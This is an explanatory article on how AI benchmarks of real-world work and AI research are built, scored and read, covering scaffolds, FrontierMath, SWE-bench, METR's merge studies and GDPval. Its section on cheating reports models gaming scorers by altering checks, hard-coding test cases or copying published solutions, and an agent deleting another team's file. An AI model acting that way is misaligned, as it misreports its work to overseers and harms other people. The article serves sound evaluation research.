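# Benchmarks of real-world work and AI research: how they are designed, graded and interpreted

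## What a benchmark measures, and why most use tasks a program can score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, which developers and outside evaluators use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. The tasks range from exam questions to jobs that would take a skilled person days. Most benchmarks use automatic scoring, in which a program decides whether the answer is right, for instance by running tests on submitted code or comparing a number with a stored solution. Subjective grading relies on a person's or a model's judgement of quality, and it is the only way to assess a great deal of paid work, such as a legal memo, a floor plan or a market study. Benchmarks of real-world work try to measure how well AI models produce such things, and benchmarks of AI research how well they do the work of building AI systems.

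### From prompt to score

A single coding task shows the parts of an evaluation. One task in the collection of METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, starts with a Python tool for testing trades against past data. The instruction is to make the tool faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor, without changing what the tool does. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that human programmers need about eight hours for the task.

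The instruction and the files make up the task. The model cannot open a file or run a command by itself, so the evaluator runs it inside a scaffold, which is software that shows it the files, executes the commands it writes, returns the output and lets it try again. When the model finishes or uses up its allowance, the scorer grades its work. For a job of this kind, a program can run the old and new versions on the same inputs, check that the outputs agree and time both. The eight hours are the human baseline, which is the result skilled people get on the same task or the time they take. METR obtained its baselines by paying programmers and timing them. Finally, the evaluator combines the results from all the tasks into one number, usually the percentage solved. METR converts its results into a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, measured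 by how long the task takes skilled people.

Each of these parts involves decisions that the reported number does not show. The research group Epoch AI describes the full procedure for its mathematics benchmark in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The model receives a problem and a tool for running Python, with a limit of 30 seconds per run. It must submit a short Python function that returns the answer. It can use up to one million tokens (the fragments of words in which models read and write), and once it passes 660,000 the scaffold forces it to submit. The model earns one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong or missing one. The prompt also asks for an explanation, but this does not count toward the score, so a model can earn the point by guessing correctly.

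Changing only the scaffold can change a model's score substantially. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments in which the player must work out the goal without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard scaffold, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. With a second scaffold, which preserved the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, it scored 98.6% at the same effort level and 99.9% at a lower one. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the 99.9% and explains the scaffold in a footnote. Its tables also report the best score at any effort level. A benchmark score therefore depends on the scaffold and budget as well as the model, so comparing two models requires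 keeping the scaffold and budget the same.

### Why programs do most of the scoring

Once someone has written the tasks and the checking program, scoring a model's answers automatically costs almost nothing, though running the model can still be expensive (the ARC-AGI-3 runs just described cost roughly $19,000 and $26,000). Subjective grading, by contrast, takes hours of experts' time for every new model. Automatic scoring is also repeatable. The same answer gets the same verdict in any laboratory and in any year, whereas experts might grade it differently.

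Repeatability matters because the alternative is to judge models by their announced successes, such as those on open problems in mathematics that Adamczewski and Bloom discuss in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Developers announce successes but not failures, so the public sees "a numerator without a denominator". The number of attempts, the cost and the amount of human help often remain unknown too. A benchmark with a fixed list of problems, a fixed budget and no human guidance removes those uncertainties, but it doesn't rule out contamination, the possibility that the solution was already in the model's training data.

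Tasks that a program can score are convenient for training as well as for benchmarks. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt a task many times, scores each attempt, and adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This requires an enormous number of scores, which a program can supply.

Benchmarks for AI agents (models that act through tools over many steps) reflect these conveniences in the kinds of work they cover. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) took a sample of the 72,342 tasks in 43 benchmarks and had a language model match them to the occupations in a US government database. The tasks cluster heavily in the computer and mathematical category, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management, where 88% of the work is digital, accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark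 examples, and legal work, which is 70% digital, accounts for 0.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to convenience, in particular to instructions that are easy to write and results that are easy to verify. They infer this motive from the distribution and did not ask the benchmarks' designers, but it is hard to think of another reason why legal work should be so rare.

### When scores rise faster than useful ability

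If a developer trains a model on thousands of programming exercises with automatic tests, and the model becomes much better at programming, its higher score on a programming benchmark reflects a real improvement. It would be a mistake to treat that score as a sign of progress in work generally, because nobody had a comparable supply of training signals for negotiating a contract or deciding which experiment deserves a year's effort. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, similarly reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

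The most systematic evidence on speed comes from Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which analyzes four measures of progress: Epoch's own index, which combines many benchmarks; METR's time horizon; a composite of mathematics tests; and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models must submit working code. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight candidate curves to the earlier results, from a straight line to a curve that rises to infinity, and checked how well each predicted later results, chiefly over the following six months. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines described the results best, one for older models and one for "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. When reasoning models arrived in 2024, performance made a one-off jump, and it then improved two to three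 times as fast as it had with older models.

Epoch adds that the three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where laboratories had deliberately sought improvement and programs can verify answers, so progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much. The analysis cannot settle whether it did, since none of the four measures concentrates on such work. Ease of checking cannot be the whole explanation, because a program also scores WeirdML V2, the measure that did not accelerate. WeirdML V2 differs from the others in its odd format, with five attempts and no outside tools, which recent training has not focused on. This suggests that the speed of progress depends on what developers train for, and that checkability matters because it determines what they can train for. The evidence for this is thin, however, as Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML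 results from before reasoning models.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates models. FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, reached that point in fourteen months. henry (2026) recounts its history in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the original 50 problems, each spending some weeks on a piece of research and turning the result into a question with a checkable answer. Epoch thought AI might not solve some of them for decades. At the launch in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a later score of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%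 and solved the last problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

The first and last of these figures come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch released a revision of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of its problems. It corrected twelve Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43. The faulty problems may well have lowered earlier scores. But models had solved only three problems at the launch. Even if all three were among the 31 that needed no correction, the score on those 31 would have been about 10%, so the errors cannot account for much of the rise.

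Another worry is that OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had access to 28 of the 48 problems then in Tier 4. But GPT-5.4 Pro scored 55% on the problems Epoch had withheld and 25% on those OpenAI could see, the opposite of what we would expect if access had inflated the model's score.

Two of the 43 problems are public, and Epoch scores models on the other 41. A score of 97.6% therefore means that a model solved 40 of the 41, and each problem is worth 2.4 percentage points. A stronger model than GPT-6 Astra could solve at most one more. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has a score of 87.8% in OpenAI's announcement and 90.2% in the QbitAI article, a difference of one problem. *FrontierMath Erdős*, the successor that Adamczewski and Bloom built, contains 68 problems that were still open in August 2026 and requires a proof that a computer can check. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored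 3% and the four other systems scored zero.

### What makes a task realistic

Harder problems are one response to saturation, but they do not make a benchmark more like a job. In a trading firm, the request to speed up METR's Python tool would probably begin with a complaint that the reports arrive late. Somebody would have to find out whether the tool was the cause, and whether the firm wanted faster reports or just fewer of them. The person doing the work would have to learn things nobody had written down, such as which oddities in the output other teams relied on, and would move between several programs and files. Colleagues would object or change their minds partway through. The job might take weeks, and at the end someone would have to judge whether the deliverable, or finished product, was good enough to use.

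Evaluators who call a task realistic are referring to several properties: missing context, several files and tools, ambiguous aims, long duration, other people, and quality that someone must judge. A task can have some of these without the others. METR's version is long by benchmark standards and uses a programmer's ordinary tools, but its aim is unambiguous. Lee points out that the neglected properties matter more as models take on longer work, and that firms struggle to judge their human employees' performance in the same situations.

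Existing benchmarks cover these properties unevenly. Wang and colleagues found that 27.0% of the tasks they examined require only one skill, and 32.6% require four or more. Only 8.5% draw on more than three fields of work. The benchmarks include almost no interaction with other people, which is part of most occupations.

### Research automation

Research on AI has all of these properties. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development into coming up with ideas and choosing among them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Research automation means using AI for some or all of these steps, from a model that suggests hypotheses to a team of AI systems that does everything.

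Researchers measure how well AI systems can do AI research because this ability could create a feedback loop, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a METR pilot study, cites economic models that predict many years of progress, at the current rate, within months. Chan and colleagues are less sure how large the effect would be, because shortages of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into organisations could reduce it. They also ask whether safety research would speed up as much as capabilities research, and whether people could still review automated researchers' work.

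Benchmarks give only partial answers to these questions. Most cover software engineering and leave out the ambiguous objectives, long projects and messy feedback of research. Chan and colleagues argue that a rising score can show that automation is getting closer, but not how far away it remains. Direct observation inside a company would be better evidence, but outsiders can rarely publish it in full, whereas a benchmark produces a result that other people can examine. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

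### Realism, cost and repeatability

Making tasks more realistic costs more money or gives designers less control. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) compares ways of constructing work tasks and finds that tasks designed by experts state their requirements most precisely, while tasks built from professional workspaces come closest to how work is actually delegated. Precise requirements allow a program, or two graders working separately, to reach the same verdict. Making a task as vague as a real request makes it more like work but leaves graders more to disagree about.

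Long tasks are also expensive. METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one human baseline for a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, if METR could find experienced people free to spend a month on it. Baselines for a hundred such tasks would cost at least $800,000, and expert grading would add to that. An evaluator with less money can use fewer tasks, but then one lucky or unlucky result shifts the score more. Shorter tasks would also reduce the cost, but they leave out most of what happens in a month of work.

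## Work that passes automatic tests and is still not usable

Automatic scoring should work better for software than for almost any other kind of work, because programmers already write tests to check their code. In an open-source project, a contributor proposes a code change, called a pull request, and usually includes tests. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, then merges the change into the main version or asks for improvements. A benchmark designer can take a past change, restore the code to its state before that change, ask a model to write the change itself, and run the original contributor's tests on the result. METR has twice compared the results of such tests with human reviewers' judgments. In both studies, much of the code that passed the tests was not good enough to merge.

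### Working code with the rest of the job undone

METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 tasks from two mature open-source projects: 15 from stdlib-js (about 8 million lines of code) and three from hypothesis (about 100,000). METR took the tasks from its controlled trial of whether AI tools speed up experienced developers, so it knew that the projects' own contributors had needed between 20 minutes and four hours per task, and 1.3 hours on average.

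Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, attempted each task in a simple scaffold without seeing the tests. METR then scored its work in two ways. Algorithmic scoring required the code to pass all of the human contributor's tests. For holistic scoring, someone at METR read the code and judged whether a maintainer could merge it without substantial extra work.

The model passed the tests in 38% of its runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR then read one run for each of 15 tasks. Four had passed the tests, but none of the 15 was ready to merge.

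| Fault found by the reviewer | Runs that passed the tests (4) | Runs that failed the tests (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
| Too few tests written for the new code | 4 | 10 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 3 | 8 of the 9 that needed it |
| Formatting or type errors | 3 | 8 |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or fragile code | 2 | 7 |

Every run had at least three of the five faults. The faults were about as common in the runs that passed as in those that failed, except for a wrong core function, which the tests are meant to catch. Four passing runs are too few for a precise comparison, but they show that a model can pass a thorough set of tests and still leave much of the job undone.

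One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting characters such as emoji, which a computer may store as several units. The model's function passed the 26 tests that the human contributor had written. But the model wrote its own code for counting characters, although the project already had a function for that, and added redundant input checks. Its tests, documentation and formatting also did not meet the project's standards. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

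Runs that passed the tests would have taken an average of 26 minutes to repair, compared with 42 minutes across all 15 runs. That is about a third of the time the contributors had needed for a whole task, so on this estimate the model's code was still worth having. The estimate is rough because the people who made it do not maintain either project, and in practice someone would first have to read the code closely enough to find the faults.

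### What maintainers would merge

METR's second study was larger and used real maintainers. It drew on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the set as a human-validated selection from an older benchmark. For each problem, the model receives a description of a bug or missing feature and the code from before the fix. One set of tests checks whether the model has solved the problem, and another checks whether it has broken anything else.

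METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 solutions by five AI models to 95 of the problems and decided whether they would accept each one or request changes. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written the code. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

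Maintainers disagree with one another and with their own earlier decisions, so a rejection does not prove that the code is bad. To measure this inconsistency, METR mixed in 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treated 68% as the highest rate anyone could expect and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still an average of 24 percentage points below the models' test scores. Roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests would not have been merged.

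Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Together the two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the problems, and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. The adjustment is based on only 47 human solutions, and METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty from this small sample. The true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human solutions, since these were already in their projects. That would have raised the human acceptance rate and made the adjusted gap look larger. Neither problem seems big enough to remove the gap.

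Maintainers rejected some solutions only for code quality, such as ignoring a project's conventions. In other cases, they found that the solution broke other code or did not fix the reported problem, despite passing the tests. The gap varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Because a single maintainer reviewed all the pytest solutions, it is hard to tell how much of that difference comes from the project and how much from the reviewer.

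The choice of scorer has an even larger effect on time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% chance of passing the tests on problems that take a person about 50 minutes, but the figure fell to about 8 minutes when success meant acceptance by maintainers. Both figures are imprecise because most SWE-bench problems are short and similar in length. The evidence that the gap is growing is even weaker. Acceptance by maintainers rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference fell to 4 points, well within the margin of error, when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

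### Tests that check too little or demand too much

The solutions that maintainers rejected for faulty behaviour were false passes, because the tests checked too little. In one small example from METR's 2025 study, the task was to write a function that applies an operation to every item in a list. The human version returned nothing, while the model's returned the list, and the two handled empty positions differently. The tests covered neither difference, and the instructions did not specify which behaviour was correct.

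Tests can also be too strict and fail good work. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly for this reason. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

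In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way. In one problem, the task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type annotations. The tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed immediately. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that was not in the description. For instance, one contributor had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function with a single change, and the tests covered all three bugs even though the description mentioned only one.

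About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the share at 5% to 10%. Three experts had screened every problem before the benchmark's release, so even careful checking evidently misses many flaws. METR found far fewer cases of excessive strictness when maintainers reviewed solutions that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected acceptable work for only one problem in 27. But METR did not choose those solutions at random, and OpenAI had deliberately looked at problems that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests would be concentrated.

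OpenAI's other reason was contamination. Its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release history. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description. Gemini 3 Flash could do this given only a problem's ID.

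The two defects make each other worse, because a programmer who remembers the answer passes an unfair test that one working from the description fails. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, and some of that rise may be due to models remembering answers. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the audit's findings, because Anthropic's models had led the benchmark for most of its history. But it published examples from specific problems, which anyone can check against the public code.

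OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. They have tests that are too strict, instructions that are incomplete or misleading, or tests that let unfinished work through. Human reviewers chose this last fault as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed a considerable number of broken ones. Some of its passes and some of its failures are therefore undeserved, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

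OpenAI attributes these faults to how designers build such benchmarks. A contributor writes tests to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers, and has no reason to allow for every other acceptable solution.

### Cheating on the scorer

A model can also pass by exploiting the scoring. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) calls this reward hacking and defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. A model might alter the scoring program, write code that works only for the test cases, or look up a published answer. In several runs of METR's 2025 study, the model found the human contributor's solution online. METR discovered this by reading the records of the runs, and it excluded the affected runs, which would have counted as successes on test results alone.

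Cheating can inflate benchmark scores. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of 23 cybersecurity exercises and audited the record of every attempt. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Telling the models to solve the exercises legitimately did not stop the cheating. The harshest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed exercises by cheating.

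How often agents cheat also depends on what they learn about the acceptance rule. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 33% of agents cheated in the first round after being told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated.

How often agents cheat on ordinary tasks differs greatly between models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates averaged over 25 scenarios. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a rate of 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. That difference is far too large to be chance, but small differences mean little because Gray Swan repeated each test only five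 times. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%.

We cannot infer from these rates how much of a model's score on another benchmark is false, because Gray Swan tested its own scenarios and its definition of cheating covers more than deceiving a scorer. In one case, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The rates do show that evaluators cannot discount every model's score by the same amount for cheating. They have to inspect the runs, and Efroni warns that both human inspection and AI judges can be unreliable. He proposes instead to plant shortcuts in the tasks, chosen so that a program can detect when a model uses them.

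### What instructions and feedback might change

METR does not conclude from the merge study that the models could not write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no instructions about what the maintainers expected. Human contributors usually get comments and revise their work, and the 47 human solutions in the study had already been through that process. With clearer instructions and a round of review, the models might have corrected many of the faults in style and documentation.

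The main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, so faults in code quality do respond to further development. Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, dates from September 2025, and current models may do considerably better. Many projects are also less demanding than the ones METR chose. For example, a script that someone will use once hardly needs documentation.

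But instructions alone may not be enough. In the 2025 study, METR told the model to run any formatting checks that the project provided, and 11 of the 15 runs still had formatting or type errors. An unstated convention also doesn't explain why a solution fails to fix the bug. A maintainer could point out the bug and let the model try again, but the maintainer would then be doing part of the work, and a fair test would have to count that time. METR suggests comparing how long AI agents and human developers take to reach a finished solution, including review and revision.

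## Blind comparison with a professional's work: GDPval

Most professional work has no equivalent of a software project's test suite. An evaluator can still give the same assignment to a model and a professional, then ask a second professional which result is better. OpenAI built a benchmark of office work around this method, called pairwise comparison. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's design and first results. The name refers to gross domestic product (GDP), which OpenAI used to decide what kinds of work to include.

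### Choosing the occupations

OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024, such as manufacturing, finance, health care and government. Within each sector, it looked for the five predominantly digital occupations that paid the most in total wages. To decide which occupations were digital, it took each one's task list from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database. GPT-4o labelled each task as digital or not, and OpenAI weighted the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its weighted tasks were digital.

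This produced 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) lists them all, from lawyers and mechanical engineers to concierges and order clerks. OpenAI put each occupation in the sector that employs the most people in that occupation, which led to some odd placements, such as private detectives under retail trade.

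GDPval tests only the computer work of these occupations. The tasks for registered nurses, for example, involve writing documents such as care plans, so a high score for nursing is not evidence of skill in bedside care.

### Writing the tasks

Professionals with at least four years of experience in the occupation, and 14 on average, wrote the tasks. OpenAI accepted fewer than a tenth of applicants. Each expert wrote a request modelled on real work, supplied any files it required, and produced the deliverable. At least three reviewers then checked each task, including someone from the same occupation who confirmed that a colleague could complete it from the information given. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation, and its launch results come from these 220.

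Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces one of the public tasks, which is for an audio technician working with a touring band. The technician must draw a clear one-page plan of the stage, with matching lists of inputs and outputs, as a PDF that each venue can use to set up before the band arrives. The request says which of the five musicians sing, who listens through earphones and who needs a loudspeaker, and which instruments the bass player brings. It also specifies that the drummer's loudspeaker goes at about the ten o'clock position, that the front of the stage is at the bottom of the page, and that the numbering runs counterclockwise.

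About two-thirds of the tasks come with at least one reference file, such as a spreadsheet, photo, audio recording or engineering drawing. The typical task has one reference file and asks for one file in return, though one task has 38 reference files. The experts estimated that the public tasks take from half an hour to 100 hours, with a median of five hours.

### Comparing the deliverables

Another professional from the same occupation grades the work. The grader sees the request, the reference files and the unlabeled deliverables, then ranks the deliverables and explains the ranking. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. For the launch results, each model attempted each task three times, and three graders compared each attempt with the expert's work, for a total of nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model.

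The comparison was not perfectly blind. OpenAI removed model names from the filenames but did not change the writing, and some models have recognisable habits. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. A grader who noticed could have been biased for or against the work by their general opinion of AI.

A comparison also shows only which deliverable is better, not whether either is good. When OpenAI asked more experts to review deliverables by GPT-5 that had lost, they rated about 29% bad or worse, including 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis. In another 23% of ratings, the new expert disagreed with the first and preferred the model's version. Nearly half were acceptable but weaker than the human work, so a client could have used many of the losing deliverables. OpenAI did not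 run the same check on the winning ones, some of which may have beaten poor human work.

### Counting ties

Suppose graders make 100 comparisons, and the model wins 45, ties 15 and loses 40. There are three common ways to turn this into a score.

| Measure | Calculation | Model | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | wins ÷ comparisons | 45% | 40% |
| Win-or-tie rate | (wins + ties) ÷ comparisons | 60% | 55% |
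| Ties as half-wins | (wins + ½ ties) ÷ comparisons | 52.5% | 47.5% |

Someone can make the model look weak by reporting that it beat the professional less than half the time, or strong by reporting that it did at least as well in 60% of cases. But the professional also did at least as well as the model in 55% of cases, so a win-or-tie rate above 50% does not show that the model is better. If two equally good workers tie 15% of the time, each has a win-or-tie rate of 57.5%. A score of 50% always means equality only when each tie counts as half a win.

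OpenAI's headline figure, the win-or-tie rate, is a sensible measure of whether a model's work could replace the professional's without loss of quality, since a tie is then good enough. Without the share of ties, however, it is a poor guide to which of the two does better work.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

At the launch in September 2025, OpenAI compared seven models. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. This is "just under half", as the launch page says, although the paper calls it "just over half" at one point. In the paper's cost analysis, win rates rise from 12.5% for GPT-4o, released in spring 2024, to 39.0% for GPT-5, released in summer 2025. Models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer.

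Appearance had a considerable effect on the results. Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for layout and formatting, and GPT-5 for accuracy. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. When OpenAI told it to convert its files to images and check them before submitting, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points. The models also had different tools. OpenAI ran Claude through Claude's ordinary user interface to use a new file-creation feature, and gave its own models web search and a tool for running code. Some of the difference between Claude and GPT-5 therefore comes from the products the models were run in.

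OpenAI's newest win-or-tie rates, published in *Introducing GPT-5.5* in April 2026, are 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Graders preferred the professional's work to GPT-5.5's in about 15% of comparisons. We cannot tell how often they preferred GPT-5.5's, because the announcement does not separate wins from ties. If a fifth of the comparisons were ties, the win rate would be about 65%. A score from 220 tasks can have a margin of error of around five points, so small differences between models deserve little attention.

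OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article by the news site EconoTimes. It reported the model's results on other tests of computer work, such as Agents' Last Exam and OSWorld. A win-or-tie rate of 85% on GDPval leaves limited room for improvement. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that their measure has no upper limit, because a strong model's deliverables could replace the professional's as the standard of comparison. The benchmark would then still be useful for ranking models, but its scores would no longer compare them with human work.

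### GDPval-AA: models against each other

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, compares models with each other on GDPval's 220 public tasks. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes this version, called GDPval-AA. Every model runs in the same scaffold, where it can run code, search the web, open web pages and, if it accepts image input, view images. It has up to 250 turns to produce its files, or it can end the task without finishing.

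A model grader then compares two models' deliverables for the same task, labelled A and B at random, and picks the better one or calls a tie. For each comparison, Artificial Analysis uses one of three graders: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5. Tasks with audio or video always go to Gemini. Early comparisons pair each model with many different opponents, and later ones mostly pair models with similar ratings, because a contest with an obvious winner adds little information. Using model graders makes thousands of comparisons affordable, although OpenAI found that its own automatic grader agreed with experts slightly less often than experts agreed with each other.

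Artificial Analysis converts the results into Elo ratings, a scale that originated in chess. The gap between two ratings gives the expected score of the higher-rated model, with ties as half-wins:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A rating gap of 0 gives a 50% chance of winning. For a gap of 100, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and 1 ÷ 1.56 is about 64%. A gap of 200 gives 76%, and a gap of 400 gives 91%, or odds of ten to one. A statistical procedure finds the ratings that make the observed results most likely. It also corrects for grader reliability, since unreliable graders make contests look closer than they are.

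The formula can also convert a score into a lead. The model with 45 wins, 15 ties and 40 losses scores 52.5%, which corresponds to a lead of 17 points. Mistakenly using its win-or-tie rate of 60% would give a lead of 70 points.

Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, so Artificial Analysis arbitrarily sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rating, 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. A 9-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 51%, and the margins of error are about 26 points, so the order of these three is uncertain. Claude Fable 5.2 had a rating of 1830, so Opus 5.5 should beat it about 55% of the time, ignoring ties.

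Ratings from different versions are not comparable. In the first version, Gemini 3 Pro was the only grader and GPT-5.2 led with 1428, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first with 1890. That is higher than Opus 5.5's current rating, but only because Artificial Analysis has since changed the scale.

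GDPval-AA's ratings also do not compare models with people, because its contests do not include the professionals' deliverables. A rating of 1866 shows that a model usually beats other models, but not whether its work is as good as an expert's.

### Speed and cost

OpenAI states on its launch page that models complete GDPval tasks about 100 times faster and cheaper than experts. These figures compare only the model's running time and fee with the expert's time and wages. OpenAI warns there that they leave out human oversight, repeated attempts and the work of fitting the result into a workplace.

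The paper has a more useful calculation. It imagines a professional who asks the model for the deliverable, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if it is not good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's running time, R the time to review its work, w the model's win rate and H the time the professional needs alone. On average H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the experts, so M was about four and a half minutes, and w was 39%. The total is then about 360 minutes, which makes the professional 1.12 times as fast as without the model. The same calculation with wages and fees gives a cost advantage of 1.18.

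Review time removes most of the benefit. Trying the model saves time only if w is greater than (M + R) ÷ H, or about 28% with GPT-5's figures. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have slowed its user down. Even a model whose work was always acceptable would make the professional only 3.6 times as fast, because each deliverable would still need nearly two hours of review. At GPT-5.5's rate of 84.9%, with ties counted as acceptable and the other times unchanged, the professional would be about 2.3 times as fast. Better models may make review faster, or slower if their mistakes are harder to find.

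OpenAI also considers a professional who keeps asking until the model succeeds, which raises GPT-5's advantage to a factor of 1.39 in time and 1.63 in cost. This estimate applies the average win rate to every attempt at every task. Patwardhan and colleagues think this understates the advantage, because a professional would improve the prompt after each failure. It could also overstate the advantage, since a model that fails a task once may be unable to do it at all.

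The calculation also understates the savings from using a model by assuming that the professional starts from scratch after a failure, although many of the losing deliverables were usable, and by allowing no time for checking human work. It overstates them by assuming that the reviewer notices every serious error and by leaving out the cost of catastrophic errors. The working times are the experts' own estimates, which other experts checked, and the wages are the median for each occupation, which is probably less than such experienced people earn.

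### What the tasks leave out

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval differs from a job. The model gets one attempt and can't ask a client questions or respond to feedback. The request gives the model all the information it needs. All the work is done on a computer, and OpenAI excluded tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, private personal data, specialised commercial software or communication with other people. The public tasks cover 208 of the 1,470 tasks O*NET lists for these occupations, about 14%.

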